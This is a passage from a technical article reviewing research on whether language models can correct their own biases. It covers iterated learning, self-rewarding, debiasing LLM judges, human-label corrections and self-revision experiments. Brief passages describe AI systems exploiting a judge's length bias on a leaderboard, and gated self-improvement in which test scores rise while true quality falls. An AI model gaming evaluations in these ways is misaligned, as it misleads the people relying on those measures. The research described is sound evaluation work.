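With these numbers, a model adopts the rare-word habit only if all three examples are rare. A predecessor with that habit writes three rare examples 34% of the time, so its successor usually adopts the common-word habit instead. A predecessor with the common-word habit writes three rare examples less than 3% of the time. After five generations, the model has about a 96% chance of having the common-word habit, whichever habit the chain began with. The prior was 80%, so the chain has amplified it.

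Ren and colleagues prove a general version. If all learners share the same prior and each sees enough examples, the chain converges on a hypothesis at a peak of the prior. Strong evidence in the starting examples slows convergence because it competes with the prior. In their acronym experiment with a language model, the share of acronyms that were common words rose from half in the starting set to 96%.

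The theorem also covers a filter between generations, such as a test that rejects some hypotheses. The chain then converges on a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that pass. In the acronym experiment, passing on only rare examples kept the share of common words at 50%. A filter can therefore stop a bias from growing, but only if it rejects that particular bias.

Another of their experiments shows that an accurate check can leave a bias in place when no example counts against it. Models had to work out which objects turn on a light. Ren and colleagues named one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen afterwards, which biased models towards rules that listed the screen as "off", although either status fitted all eight examples. They compared passing rules on unchecked, having the model check its own rules, and having an outside program check them. For an older version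 of GPT-3.5, the final rules explained 4.8, 7.0 and 7.7 of the eight examples respectively, so the model's own checking achieved most of the improvement in fit. But across two versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, 80% to 100% of the final rules still had the planted bias after the outside check, compared with 70% to 90% with no check. (Ren and colleagues treated this bias as desirable.)

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They study models that repeatedly reward their own answers, and prove that the influence of a poor starting model decays exponentially with the number of rounds. Their result limits the probability of failure, where failing on a prompt means giving the top answer with probability 1 − δ or less. After *T* rounds with *n* samples each, that probability is at most of the order of

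[1/(γδ√*n*)] · [1/√*c* + √κ₀ / (1 + √(*nc*))^((*T*−1)/2)].

Here κ₀ is the coverage coefficient of the starting model, *c* is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence assigns to its own top answer on any prompt, and γ measures the smallest margin between a top answer and the runner-up. As *T* grows, the term containing κ₀ approaches zero.

But the top answer is the one to which the trained model gives the highest probability, and the reward is the model's own log-probability. The theorem includes no outside standard. In the nurse example, κ goes from 1.11 to 1.01 to 1.0002 as the odds of "she" go from 9 to 81 to 6,561. This is steady progress by Fu and colleagues' measure and amplification of a prior by Ren and colleagues'. The two results are compatible because the starting model's uncertainty fades, while its preferences may survive and grow stronger. Fu and colleagues describe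 the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but their theorem doesn't support that.

Additional rounds can at most halve the bound in this guarantee. Since *c* covers the starting model as well as the later ones, κ₀ can never exceed 1/*c*, so the term that vanishes is never larger than the one that remains. Fu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a single round fails with probability at least on the order of √(κ₀/*n*), ignoring a factor for model complexity, so an unsure model needs many samples even to become consistent with itself.

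### Adding an outside signal

Zenil and colleagues start from training with no selection at all. If a new model learns to match the output of an old one with distribution *Q*, its best possible result is *Q* again. Imitation by itself has no direction of improvement, and with finite samples it also loses variety. They then mix in a fraction α of data from the true distribution *P* in each round:

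*Q*(new) = α*P* + (1 − α)*Q*(old).

Each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. With 10% outside data, about 12% of the error is left after 20 rounds. The error can fall towards zero even if the fraction of outside data shrinks each round. If the fraction goes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a tenth of the error remains after nine rounds, and the rest keeps shrinking towards zero. If the fraction shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error is never removed. Under this formula, a little outside data from any source can be enough, provided that it keeps coming and is accurate about the thing the model has wrong.

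The latest version of their paper adds a simulation. Hidden rules generated 48 binary sequences, and a program that could search 11,250 candidate rules was given the first eight bits of each. Over 14 rounds, it accepted further bits as evidence, revised its choice of rule, and then predicted a 64-bit continuation. In the closed condition, the program's chosen rule supplied the new bits. Accuracy stayed nearly flat and ended at 0.538, close to chance, and the program found the right rule for only 2.1% of sequences. When the true rule revealed one randomly chosen bit per round, accuracy reached 0.990, and the program found the right rule for 87.5% of sequences. When the program could choose the bit it predicted with the least confidence, both figures reached 100%.

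In every condition, the chosen rule agreed perfectly with the evidence accepted so far, so internal agreement couldn't show which loop was learning. The verifier was a few lines of code that looked up the true bit, with no person involved. The result for the closed condition is nearly true by construction, because a rule's own predictions can never contradict it. The simulated loops also used a program with eight bits instead of a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text relevant to most questions.

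In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study gates, which are programs that must accept or reject each proposed change to an AI system. They prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject every other change. They construct a change that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected, so either verdict is wrong. This proof requires that changes can run the gate and have no time limit. If changes have a time limit and come from a finite list, a gate can test them all, but its guarantee then covers only the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of accepted changes in which the test score rises every time while true quality falls. Human ratings of a sample of answers are also a limited test, so replacing the program with people wouldn't obviously remove this problem.

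### "No new information" does not mean "no correction"

Behind many of these results is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let *M* be some fact about the world, *D* everything a model learned from, and *Y* anything that it computes from *D* without further input. Then

*I*(*M*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*M*; *D*),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Self-training can't raise what a model's output reveals about the world above what its training data revealed. The argument against unaided correction often takes the next step for granted: if no information comes in, no bias can go out.

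That step doesn't follow, because a biased model may be using its data badly. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a list of *n* places, only one of which is marked. With 1,024 places, the list contains ten bits of information about where the mark is. After checking half the places, a program has 5.5 of those bits on average. Checking the rest gives it all ten, so more computation gives the program access to information that was already in the list. They conclude that the inequality sets an upper limit but can't be used to tell which methods get close to it. Huang and colleagues rely on the same point when they describe sharpening as a way to extract "hidden knowledge".

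The absence of new information is also hard to use as a practical warning sign. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) fit a small model to one round of self-generated data and measure how much worse it predicts the next round. They stop training when the difference stays near zero. This detects whether a round contains anything new, but it would count new errors as well as new correct information.

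Pretraining text contains much that could correct a model's biases, including employment statistics, articles debunking common myths, and the objections to stereotypes mentioned earlier. The theorems about sharpening don't rule out using this material, because they compare different answers to a single prompt, and a model that is biased on one prompt may be right on another. For example, a model that makes women younger when it writes résumés might still answer correctly when asked directly whether working women in the United States are younger than working men. If so, a developer could use the direct answer to grade the résumés and train the model on the result, without any information from outside the model.

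Self-training can remove a bias only if the model sometimes produces the right answer and something selects that answer over the wrong one. Frequency and confidence are poor criteria for selection, because a common bias produces answers that are both frequent and confident. An instruction that names the bias is a better criterion, although it is a small outside signal. Whether a bias can be measured from the model's answers alone is a question of identifiability, which depends on what else is known about the errors. The data-processing inequality settles only the extreme case, in which nothing in the training text counts against a false belief and self-training therefore cannot reveal that it is false.

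## When a bias can be measured without human labels

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it. If a thermometer is off by an unknown amount, the temperature isn't identifiable from its readings, however many you take. Developers who want to estimate a judge model's biases from its own verdicts and subtract them face the same problem. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that no number of verdicts is enough to estimate some common biases.

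### Why verdicts can't separate bias from quality

Many judge models favour elaborate answers. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with the same content, it chose the more elaborate one every time. But in ordinary use, two answers rarely have the same content, and the more elaborate one may win because it is better.

Suppose a judge sees answer *a* first and answer *b* second. Xu and colleagues model the probability that it prefers *a* as

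σ(θ_a − θ_b + *c*(*x*_a − *x*_b) + κ),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts any number into a probability. θ is the quality of an answer, and *x* is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. The coefficient *c* is the bonus that the judge gives for elaboration, and κ is the bonus for coming first. Without *c* and κ, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models on human comparisons. Even that simpler model has a limit of this kind: as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comparisons identify only differences in reward, because adding the same amount to every answer's reward changes no prediction.

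Now take an elaborate answer A and a terse answer B, and let κ be 0.5. Two very different judges would give the same verdicts:

| | Quality of A | Quality of B | Bonus for elaboration (*c*) | Chance that A wins when first | Chance that A wins when second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased judge, equal answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 82% | 62% |
| Fair judge, A is better | 2 | 1 | 0 | 82% | 62% |

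The same trade works for any number of answers. Add δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract δ from *c*. The expression inside σ becomes

(θ_a + δ*x*_a) − (θ_b + δ*x*_b) + (*c* − δ)(*x*_a − *x*_b) + κ.

The δ terms cancel, so every predicted verdict stays the same.

Xu and colleagues confirmed this with real judges on 48 pools of answers. For each pool, they fixed *c* at a range of values and found the qualities and κ that best fit the verdicts each time. Within each pool, the log-likelihood was the same to four decimal places for every value of *c*. This held even for the largest pools, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

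A program that reports "debiased" scores from such data must therefore derive *c* from an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to elaboration. If elaborate answers win more often, the program counts the excess as bias.

### When correction does harm

In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues ensured that this assumption held. They assembled overviews of the Moon from true and false statements and defined quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. They then added elaboration without content to about half of the overviews, regardless of quality. Each pool had 30 overviews, five of them entirely correct. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the uncorrected ranking put 50% of the correct overviews in its top five, and the corrected ranking put 82%. Stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranked all five correct overviews at the top without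 correction, although Xu and colleagues tested those two on only three pools each.

The assumption fails on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries that people scored for quality. Longer summaries tend to be better there, so correcting for length removed real information about quality. The share of the best summaries that the ranking found fell from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had ranked, the corresponding share fell from 58% to 52%. The Nectar result is harder to interpret because GPT-4 ranks detailed answers higher, and a correction that removed a real bias would also look harmful when compared with a ranking that has the same bias.

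In simulations, correction helped less as the correlation between quality and elaboration rose, and eventually it did harm. The correlation at which it became harmful ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending mainly on the strength of the bias and the number of answers, so there is no general threshold. Correction can also fail by making a judge less sensitive. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that some debiasing procedures can turn moderate differences in quality into ties and so hide real improvements.

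### Two ways to get the missing information

A developer can test the assumption with a few pairs whose verdicts come from a trusted source, which Xu and colleagues call anchors. Their program applies a correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the anchors at least as well as the original ranking. They tested it on 60 pools, with 100 random sets of anchors for each. With five anchors, the program wrongly enabled a correction in 2 of 6,000 decisions, and with ten or more it never did. Because those decisions came from only 60 pools, the result is still compatible with failures in up to 6% of pools.

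In exchange for this safety, the program often leaves correction off when it would have helped. It enabled correction in only 34% of those cases with ten anchors and 59% with forty. The anchors are an outside signal, but they can come from a stronger judge model instead of people, provided that the model doesn't share the bias. Forty anchors from such a model would cost about 14 cents.

The other method needs no trusted verdicts, because the developer has the judge compare two versions of the same content written in different styles. If A and B in the table above are two versions of one answer, their qualities must be equal, which rules out the fair judge in the second row. The quality terms cancel, so the expression inside σ for the elaborate version's chance of winning is *c* + κ when that version comes first and *c* − κ when it comes second. Winning rates of 82% and 62% correspond to values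 of 1.5 and 0.5, so *c* is 1 and κ is 0.5.

Xu and colleagues collected verdicts on such pairs and analysed them twice. In one analysis they ignored which answers shared their content, and the data again contained no information about *c*. In the other they took the shared content into account, and the fit got worse as *c* moved away from its best value. Within one unit of that value, the log-likelihood varied by 10.8 with eight pieces of content and by 172.7 with forty. The extra information came from knowing that two answers had the same quality. Statisticians have long used this method in other fields, and Xu and colleagues say that their theorem would not surprise a specialist in psychological measurement.

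Position bias is easier to measure because a developer can swap the order of two answers. The fitted values of κ imply that, given two equally good answers in the same style, DeepSeek-chat would choose the first about 8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 81%. But measuring one bias does not correct the others. Across the five judges that strongly favored elaboration, combining verdicts from both orders left the share of correct overviews in the top five unchanged at 61%.

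### Symmetries

These methods all check whether a model's answer changes when it shouldn't. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's answer to an input *x*, and let *T* be a change to the input that shouldn't affect the answer. If *f*(*Tx*) reliably differs from *f*(*x*), we can tell that the model is wrong on at least one of the two inputs without knowing the right answer. If the model makes the same error on both, comparing the answers won't detect it. For example, a model might say people use only a tenth of their brains however someone words the question. We can therefore use a model's own answers to find a bias that breaks a known symmetry, but not a bias in its standard of quality.

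Researchers have used this principle to find several biases in judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had models judge selections of matched quality and changed only a label attributing each selection to the judge or to another model. Scores rose with the "self" label and fell with the "other" label, regardless of which model had made the selection. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for twelve biases by altering answers in ways that shouldn't matter, and reports that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several.

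When an irrelevant change to the input alters a model's answer, the difference doesn't show which answer is wrong. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a model that judged whether answers were acceptable after seeing a few examples labelled "yes" or "no". The experiment varied the balance of the labels but kept the answers the same. When most examples were labelled "yes", the judge accepted far more answers, which raised measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark. When most were labelled "no", its acceptance rate stayed close to the human consensus. The difference between the two results was visible without human labels, but the comparison with human judgments showed which result to distrust. Averaging the two would still have given too high a figure.

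The same limit applies to the résumés from the hiring example. A developer who asks for résumés under men's and women's names can see the 1.6-year age gap in the model's output. But the developer needs outside data, such as the census, to show that the gap is wrong and to tell whether the women are too young or the men too old. Training the model to ignore names could close the gap but leave both groups at the wrong age. Consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way with and without an irrelevant cue, also has this limitation.

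### Who decides that a feature should not matter

Each of these tests depends on a judgment that some feature is irrelevant. Hardly anyone would defend a judge that prefers whichever answer comes first. Stylistic features such as length are more debatable, because adding an explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

Rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, depend on which features its operators consider irrelevant. In 2024 the operators began to adjust the rankings for the length of answers and for formatting such as headings and lists. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, wrote that the definition of a confounder, a feature to adjust for, is "to some extent up to our interpretation". The operators later also adjusted for emoji and emotional tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that Grok-3 and an experimental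 version of Llama 4 Maverick then fell in the rankings and Claude 3.7 rose, although the votes were the same.

Arena can estimate a coefficient for length because each model writes answers of many lengths. But the coefficient measures bias only if a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. The Arena team acknowledges that its data can't show this, and hopes to run randomised trials. Collecting more votes wouldn't show whether voters choose long answers for their length or their substance. Since those votes are human feedback, this is a problem for the claim that correction must come from human feedback.

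People's preferences aren't always a safe guide to which features matter, either. AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a judge model compares chatbots, originally didn't adjust for length because its developers had found that people had biases similar to the judge's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that once the test became a public leaderboard, AI systems could exploit the judge's biases more than they probably could have exploited human ones.

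People usually decide which changes to an input shouldn't affect the output, but they don't need to rate any outputs to do so. One person can decide that a name shouldn't affect a résumé's score, and a program can then swap the names on thousands of résumés. A model could also propose such a rule, though someone would still have to decide whether to adopt it.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

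Sometimes no symmetry can be used to measure a bias, because the standard is what people prefer. A developer then needs some human labels, but perhaps not many, because a bias that goes in the same direction each time is easy to estimate from a sample and subtract.

Suppose a judge compares a new model with an old one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the simplest form of the correction:

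corrected win rate = judge's win rate on all pairs − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) on the pairs that people also labelled.

Suppose the judge prefers the new model in 68% of 10,000 pairs. On another 200 pairs, which people have also labelled, the judge prefers it in 70% and people prefer it in 56%. The judge's rate is therefore 14 points too high, and the corrected figure is 68 − 14 = 54%.

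The uncertainty depends on how much the judge's errors vary. Suppose the judge wrongly favours the new model on 15% of the labelled pairs and wrongly favours the old one on 1%. The difference between the verdicts is then +1 on 15% of pairs, −1 on 1% and zero on the rest, which gives a variance of 0.16 − 0.14² = 0.1404. Adding the small uncertainty from the 10,000 pairs, the standard error is

√(0.1404/200 + 0.68 · 0.32/10,000) ≈ 0.027,

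or 2.7 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone would give 56% with a standard error of 3.5 points. Matching the corrected estimate's precision would take about 340 human labels, so the judge has done the work of about 140. The correction also changes the conclusion. A 68% win rate looks decisive, whereas 54% with this much uncertainty is compatible with no difference between the models.

A less consistent judge can make the estimate worse. If it erred upwards on 30% of pairs and downwards on 16%, its average error would still be 14 points, but the standard error would be 4.7 points, more than with the human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues describe a tuned version of the correction that gives a poor judge less weight. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) studies a related method and finds that a corrected judge gives more precise results than human labels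 alone only under certain conditions, whose range widens as the judge gets more accurate.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no method of this kind can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the savings were smaller. This limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

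The labels also have to be for answers from the model being evaluated. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied corrections fitted on one model's answers and reused on another's. He scored judges on a scale from 0, where verdicts carry no information about correctness, to 1, where they are perfect. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. When Fiedler reused a correction across the two models, one comparison ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

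Some trusted labels are still necessary. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers a cheaper kind of human input, in which a person only picks which of two AI-generated labels is closer to the truth. It finds that these comparisons can make an estimate more precise, but the estimate doesn't converge on the right value without a meaningful share of true labels. Both AI labels may be too high, and picking the closer one doesn't reveal by how much.

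### Using the correction in training

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to training. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss is a number that measures how badly the model's preferences fit the labels. Their corrected loss is

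average loss on the AI-labelled pairs − average of *w* · (loss with AI label − loss with human label) on the human-labelled pairs.

The weight *w* adjusts for differences between the two sets of pairs, which may contain answers from different sources. If the AI labels favor longer answers, both terms contain that bias, and the subtraction removes it on average.

The experiments tested the method on three tasks, with a different bias introduced into the judge for each. The judge's labels agreed with the trusted ones only 63% to 67% of the time. By default, trusted labels made up 20% of the data. The table gives the trained models' win rates against a fixed comparison, which is the model's earlier version for film reviews and existing texts for the other tasks.

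| Task | Bias built into the judge | DPO on mixed labels | With correction | DPO on trusted labels only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive film reviews | Favours the first answer when scores are close | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Favours longer summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Favours answers that it finds more probable | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed about half of the gap to fully trusted labels on film reviews and about a third on the other tasks. On summaries, it still helped when only 5% of the labels were trusted, raising the win rate from 67.1% to 69.5%. The evidence is weaker for dialogue, where each figure had a margin of error of nearly 2 points. Every result comes from a single training run.

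In these experiments, models produced the trusted labels that stood in for human feedback. A sentiment classifier labelled the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the summaries and dialogues. The same models scored the results in the table. When Xia and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna as the judge instead of Haiku, the improvement fell from 2.8 to 2.2 points on summaries and from 2.6 to 1.6 on dialogue. With 5% trusted labels, the improvement on summaries shrank to 0.4 points, within the margin of error.

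These experiments show that a small set of labels can pull training towards the preferences of their source, whether or not that source is human. Labels from Haiku correct a model towards Haiku's preferences, including any biases Haiku has. If the standard is what people prefer, the labels must come from people or from a source that a developer has checked against people's preferences.

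## Experiments that ask a model to correct its own answers

People can try to correct a model's bias without training it, by telling it to avoid the bias before it answers or by asking it to check an answer it has just given. These two requests have produced very different results.

### Telling a model to avoid stereotypes

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested whether Anthropic models with between 810 million and 175 billion weights would give less biased answers when asked to. One of their three tests was BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotypes. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather try to book an Uber, and the model has to say who was not comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every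 guess follows the stereotype, the larger models scored about 0.20. Adding the sentence "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes" lowered the largest model's score by 43%. Having the model also write out how it would avoid bias increased the reduction to 84%.

A model could get a perfect score on these questions by always refusing to guess. To rule this out, Ganguli and colleagues also used versions that include the missing fact, and accuracy on those stayed high.

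In the second test, models filled in a pronoun in sentences such as the one about a nurse's shift. Without an instruction, their use of female pronouns correlated at about 0.6 with the share of women in each occupation. The largest model could meet either of two conflicting standards when instructed. The correlation fell to nearly 0 when the researchers told it to avoid stereotypes and reason about this before answering, and rose to nearly 1 when they gave it the employment percentages to match.

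The third test used questions about whether a law professor should admit a student to a course, varying only the student's race. The largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit Black students than white students. When it was told to ignore race and prompted to reason before answering, it overcorrected and was 7 points more likely to admit Black students than white students.

The ability to follow such instructions appeared in models with 22 billion weights. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) later found it in a model with 3.8 billion weights after safety training.

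Every model that Ganguli and colleagues tested had already gone through RLHF, so the results don't show correction without human feedback. The amount of RLHF also made a large difference. With the instruction to ignore race, the largest model was 15 points less likely to admit Black students after 50 steps of RLHF, and 10 points more likely after 1,000. Human ratings may have helped by teaching the models to follow instructions, and may also have taught them about particular biases. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that BBQ scores for race and gender were low from the start because people had often probed those topics while collecting the feedback.

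But the researchers never defined bias for the models or showed them the scoring rule, so the models had to rely on a concept of bias they had already learned, perhaps from the objections to stereotypes in their pretraining text. The experiments can't separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of that text.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, tested whether a model that gives less biased answers also gets better at recognising bias. On BBQ questions about age, the small model Mistral-7B chose the unbiased answer 58.6% of the time at first, 87.0% after repeated instructions and 99.3% when it also wrote out its reasoning. They then asked it which group each question stereotyped. For four of the six kinds of bias, the model did worse at this when the prompt included its earlier self-correction than when it didn't.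 They used only questions where "unknown" is the right answer, so a growing reluctance to guess could explain the higher scores.

They also had a separate model comment on Mistral's answers. These comments worked better than the plain instruction on all twelve tests, but on four of them, the instruction combined with written reasoning worked better than the comments.

### Asking a model to check its answer

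A request to check an answer gives the model much less to work with. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again. (This is a different group from the one that studied sharpening.) Accuracy fell:

| Model | Task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
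| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | School maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | School maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 | School maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 | Common sense | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

The figures for GPT-4 and Llama 2 come from only 200 questions per task, so chance could explain the smallest changes. The large drops on common-sense questions probably happened because the wrong options look relevant and asking the model to review its answer makes it more likely to switch.

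Earlier papers had reported large gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that those papers had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. Under this rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Random guessing would produce most of that gain. Each question has five options, so a program that eliminated each rejected answer and guessed among the rest, up to twice, would correct half of the errors and reach 87.9%.

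Other gains came from unclear first prompts. In one earlier experiment, the model had to write text that included certain words, but this requirement was clearer in the request for a revision than in the original task. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8%, and revision lowered its score to 75.1%.

Having copies of a model criticise one another did not solve the problem either. When both methods used nine answers per question, debate among copies of GPT-3.5 was 83.0% accurate on school maths questions, while a majority vote was 88.2% accurate.

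Revision can repair wrong answers and spoil right ones, and Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, puts the balance in a formula:

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) · *r* − *A* · *h*.

On school maths, the small model Llama-3.1-8B got 17.4% of its first answers right. Revision repaired 35.0% of the wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of the right ones, which gives a gain of about 25.5 percentage points. If those two rates stay the same, revision stops helping once first-answer accuracy passes 65%, because a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right answers to spoil.

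A first score of 17.4% is surprisingly low for this model. *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.8% for it on the same test. From that higher score, Zhang's rates predict a loss of about 9 points, and *Self-Debias* reports a loss of 14.6. So the same model can appear good or bad at self-correction on the same test, depending on how well the experiment gets it to answer the first time.

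Zhang tested 29 open models in all. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. On the reading questions, all five wordings of the request to revise lowered accuracy on average, and forceful wordings lowered it more.

One remedy is to revise only the answers that revision is likely to improve. Zhang trained a small classifier to predict this from a model's first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory. The classifier was trained using known correct answers, so the method uses an outside signal, though not human ratings.

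### When checking is easier than answering

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the early experiments and found no fair demonstration that prompting alone lets models correct their own answers on general tasks. They attribute the difficulty to feedback, because models revise well when given reliable criticism but seldom produce reliable criticism of their own answers.

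The survey identifies three cases in which correction works. In the first, the answer is much easier to check than to produce. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately. In the second, a reliable outside source, such as a program that runs code, supplies the criticism. In the third, developers fine-tune the model to give feedback, often with more than 100,000 examples.

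Kamoi and colleagues also criticise experiments on harmful text in which the first prompt never asked for harmless text. By the same standard, a fair test using the résumés from the hiring example would tell the model to avoid age bias in the first prompt, then measure whether a review reduces the bias further.

Newer models benefit from reviewing some of their answers. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on tasks that included SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. After a review, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku went from 35.0% to 34.5% and Gemini from 84.0% to 85.1%, changes that could be due to chance.

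The difference comes mostly from how many right answers a review makes wrong. On SAT, at most 2.1% of all answers went from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on the harder reasoning and knowledge questions. Within one set of reasoning tasks, the average gain had a correlation of 0.65 with other models' ratings of how easy the answers were to check. On tasks that involved little reasoning and had no clear way to check an answer, such as recommending films, reviews tended to have no effect or make answers worse. Stav and colleagues didn't compare a review with other uses of the same computing time, such as voting, so some of the gains may come simply from a second attempt.

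A model asked to review a single résumé can't detect the age bias because the résumé, unlike a logical formula, doesn't contain everything needed to check the answer.

### Doubts that do not change the answer

Feng and colleagues forced a model's written reasoning to begin with a stereotyped step, for example that a chief executive needs to be dominant and so the male candidate is the better choice, and then let the model continue. This cut accuracy by 11.6% on CrowS-Pairs, a test that contrasts stereotyped sentences with others.

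Words such as "Wait" or "But" followed in 11.8% to 32.6% of cases, which Feng and colleagues take as signs that the model had detected a problem. Even then, the model usually went on to justify the stereotype and give a biased answer. "But" is weak evidence of doubt, since it appears in all kinds of reasoning. Still, the low accuracy in these cases suggests that a model can detect a bias without correcting it.

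The pattern also occurs without forcing, though less often than one might expect from the experiment. Qwen3-8B answered 89 of 1,000 ordinary BBQ questions incorrectly, and its reasoning relied on a stereotype in 29.2% of those errors.

Feng and colleagues also asked four small models to review and refine their complete answers. Six of the eight tests measured bias, and two measured maths and science:

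| Model | Average of eight tests | Average after revision | BBQ | BBQ after revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.4 | 63.7 | 91.2 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.4 | 70.9 | 90.6 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.5 | 64.0 | 95.2 | 91.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.3 | 42.8 | 69.8 | 50.2 |

The averages hide a lot of variation. About nine-tenths of Qwen3-8B's loss came from three tests, on predicting income, approving loans and detecting toxic comments. On the last of these, its score fell from 72.4 to 20.6. On UnQover, another test of stereotypes, revision helped two of the models, and Llama rose from 33.5 to 57.8. In a related experiment, Feng and colleagues found that models often refused to answer or wrote incoherent revisions, which lowers scores without making a model more prejudiced. So these results are good evidence that a general request for revision is unreliable,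 and weaker evidence that it strengthens stereotypes. (Feng and colleagues also developed a training method to address the problem, using example answers from GPT-4o.)

### Errors that a model fixes only in other people's text

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct the same error when it appears in a user's message and in their own answer. In one example, the model corrects a user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same statement is planted at the start of its own answer, it stops there without correcting it. If a model judges answers with the same tendencies that produced them, it should miss the error in both places.

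Suppose a model corrects a share *u* of the errors in users' messages and a share *m* of the same errors in its own text. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − *m*/*u*.

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its correction rate falls when errors are in its own text rather than in a user's message. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages and 28% of those in its own text has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4%. These models had the knowledge to correct the errors but often didn't use it on their own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, even though the word doesn't indicate what is wrong.

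Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training. In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contained no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "hmm". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets shrank the blind spot by 76.0%. Tsui argues that people write and prefer polished answers, so training on their examples and ratings rarely includes a mistake followed by its correction. If so, human feedback helped cause the blind spot.

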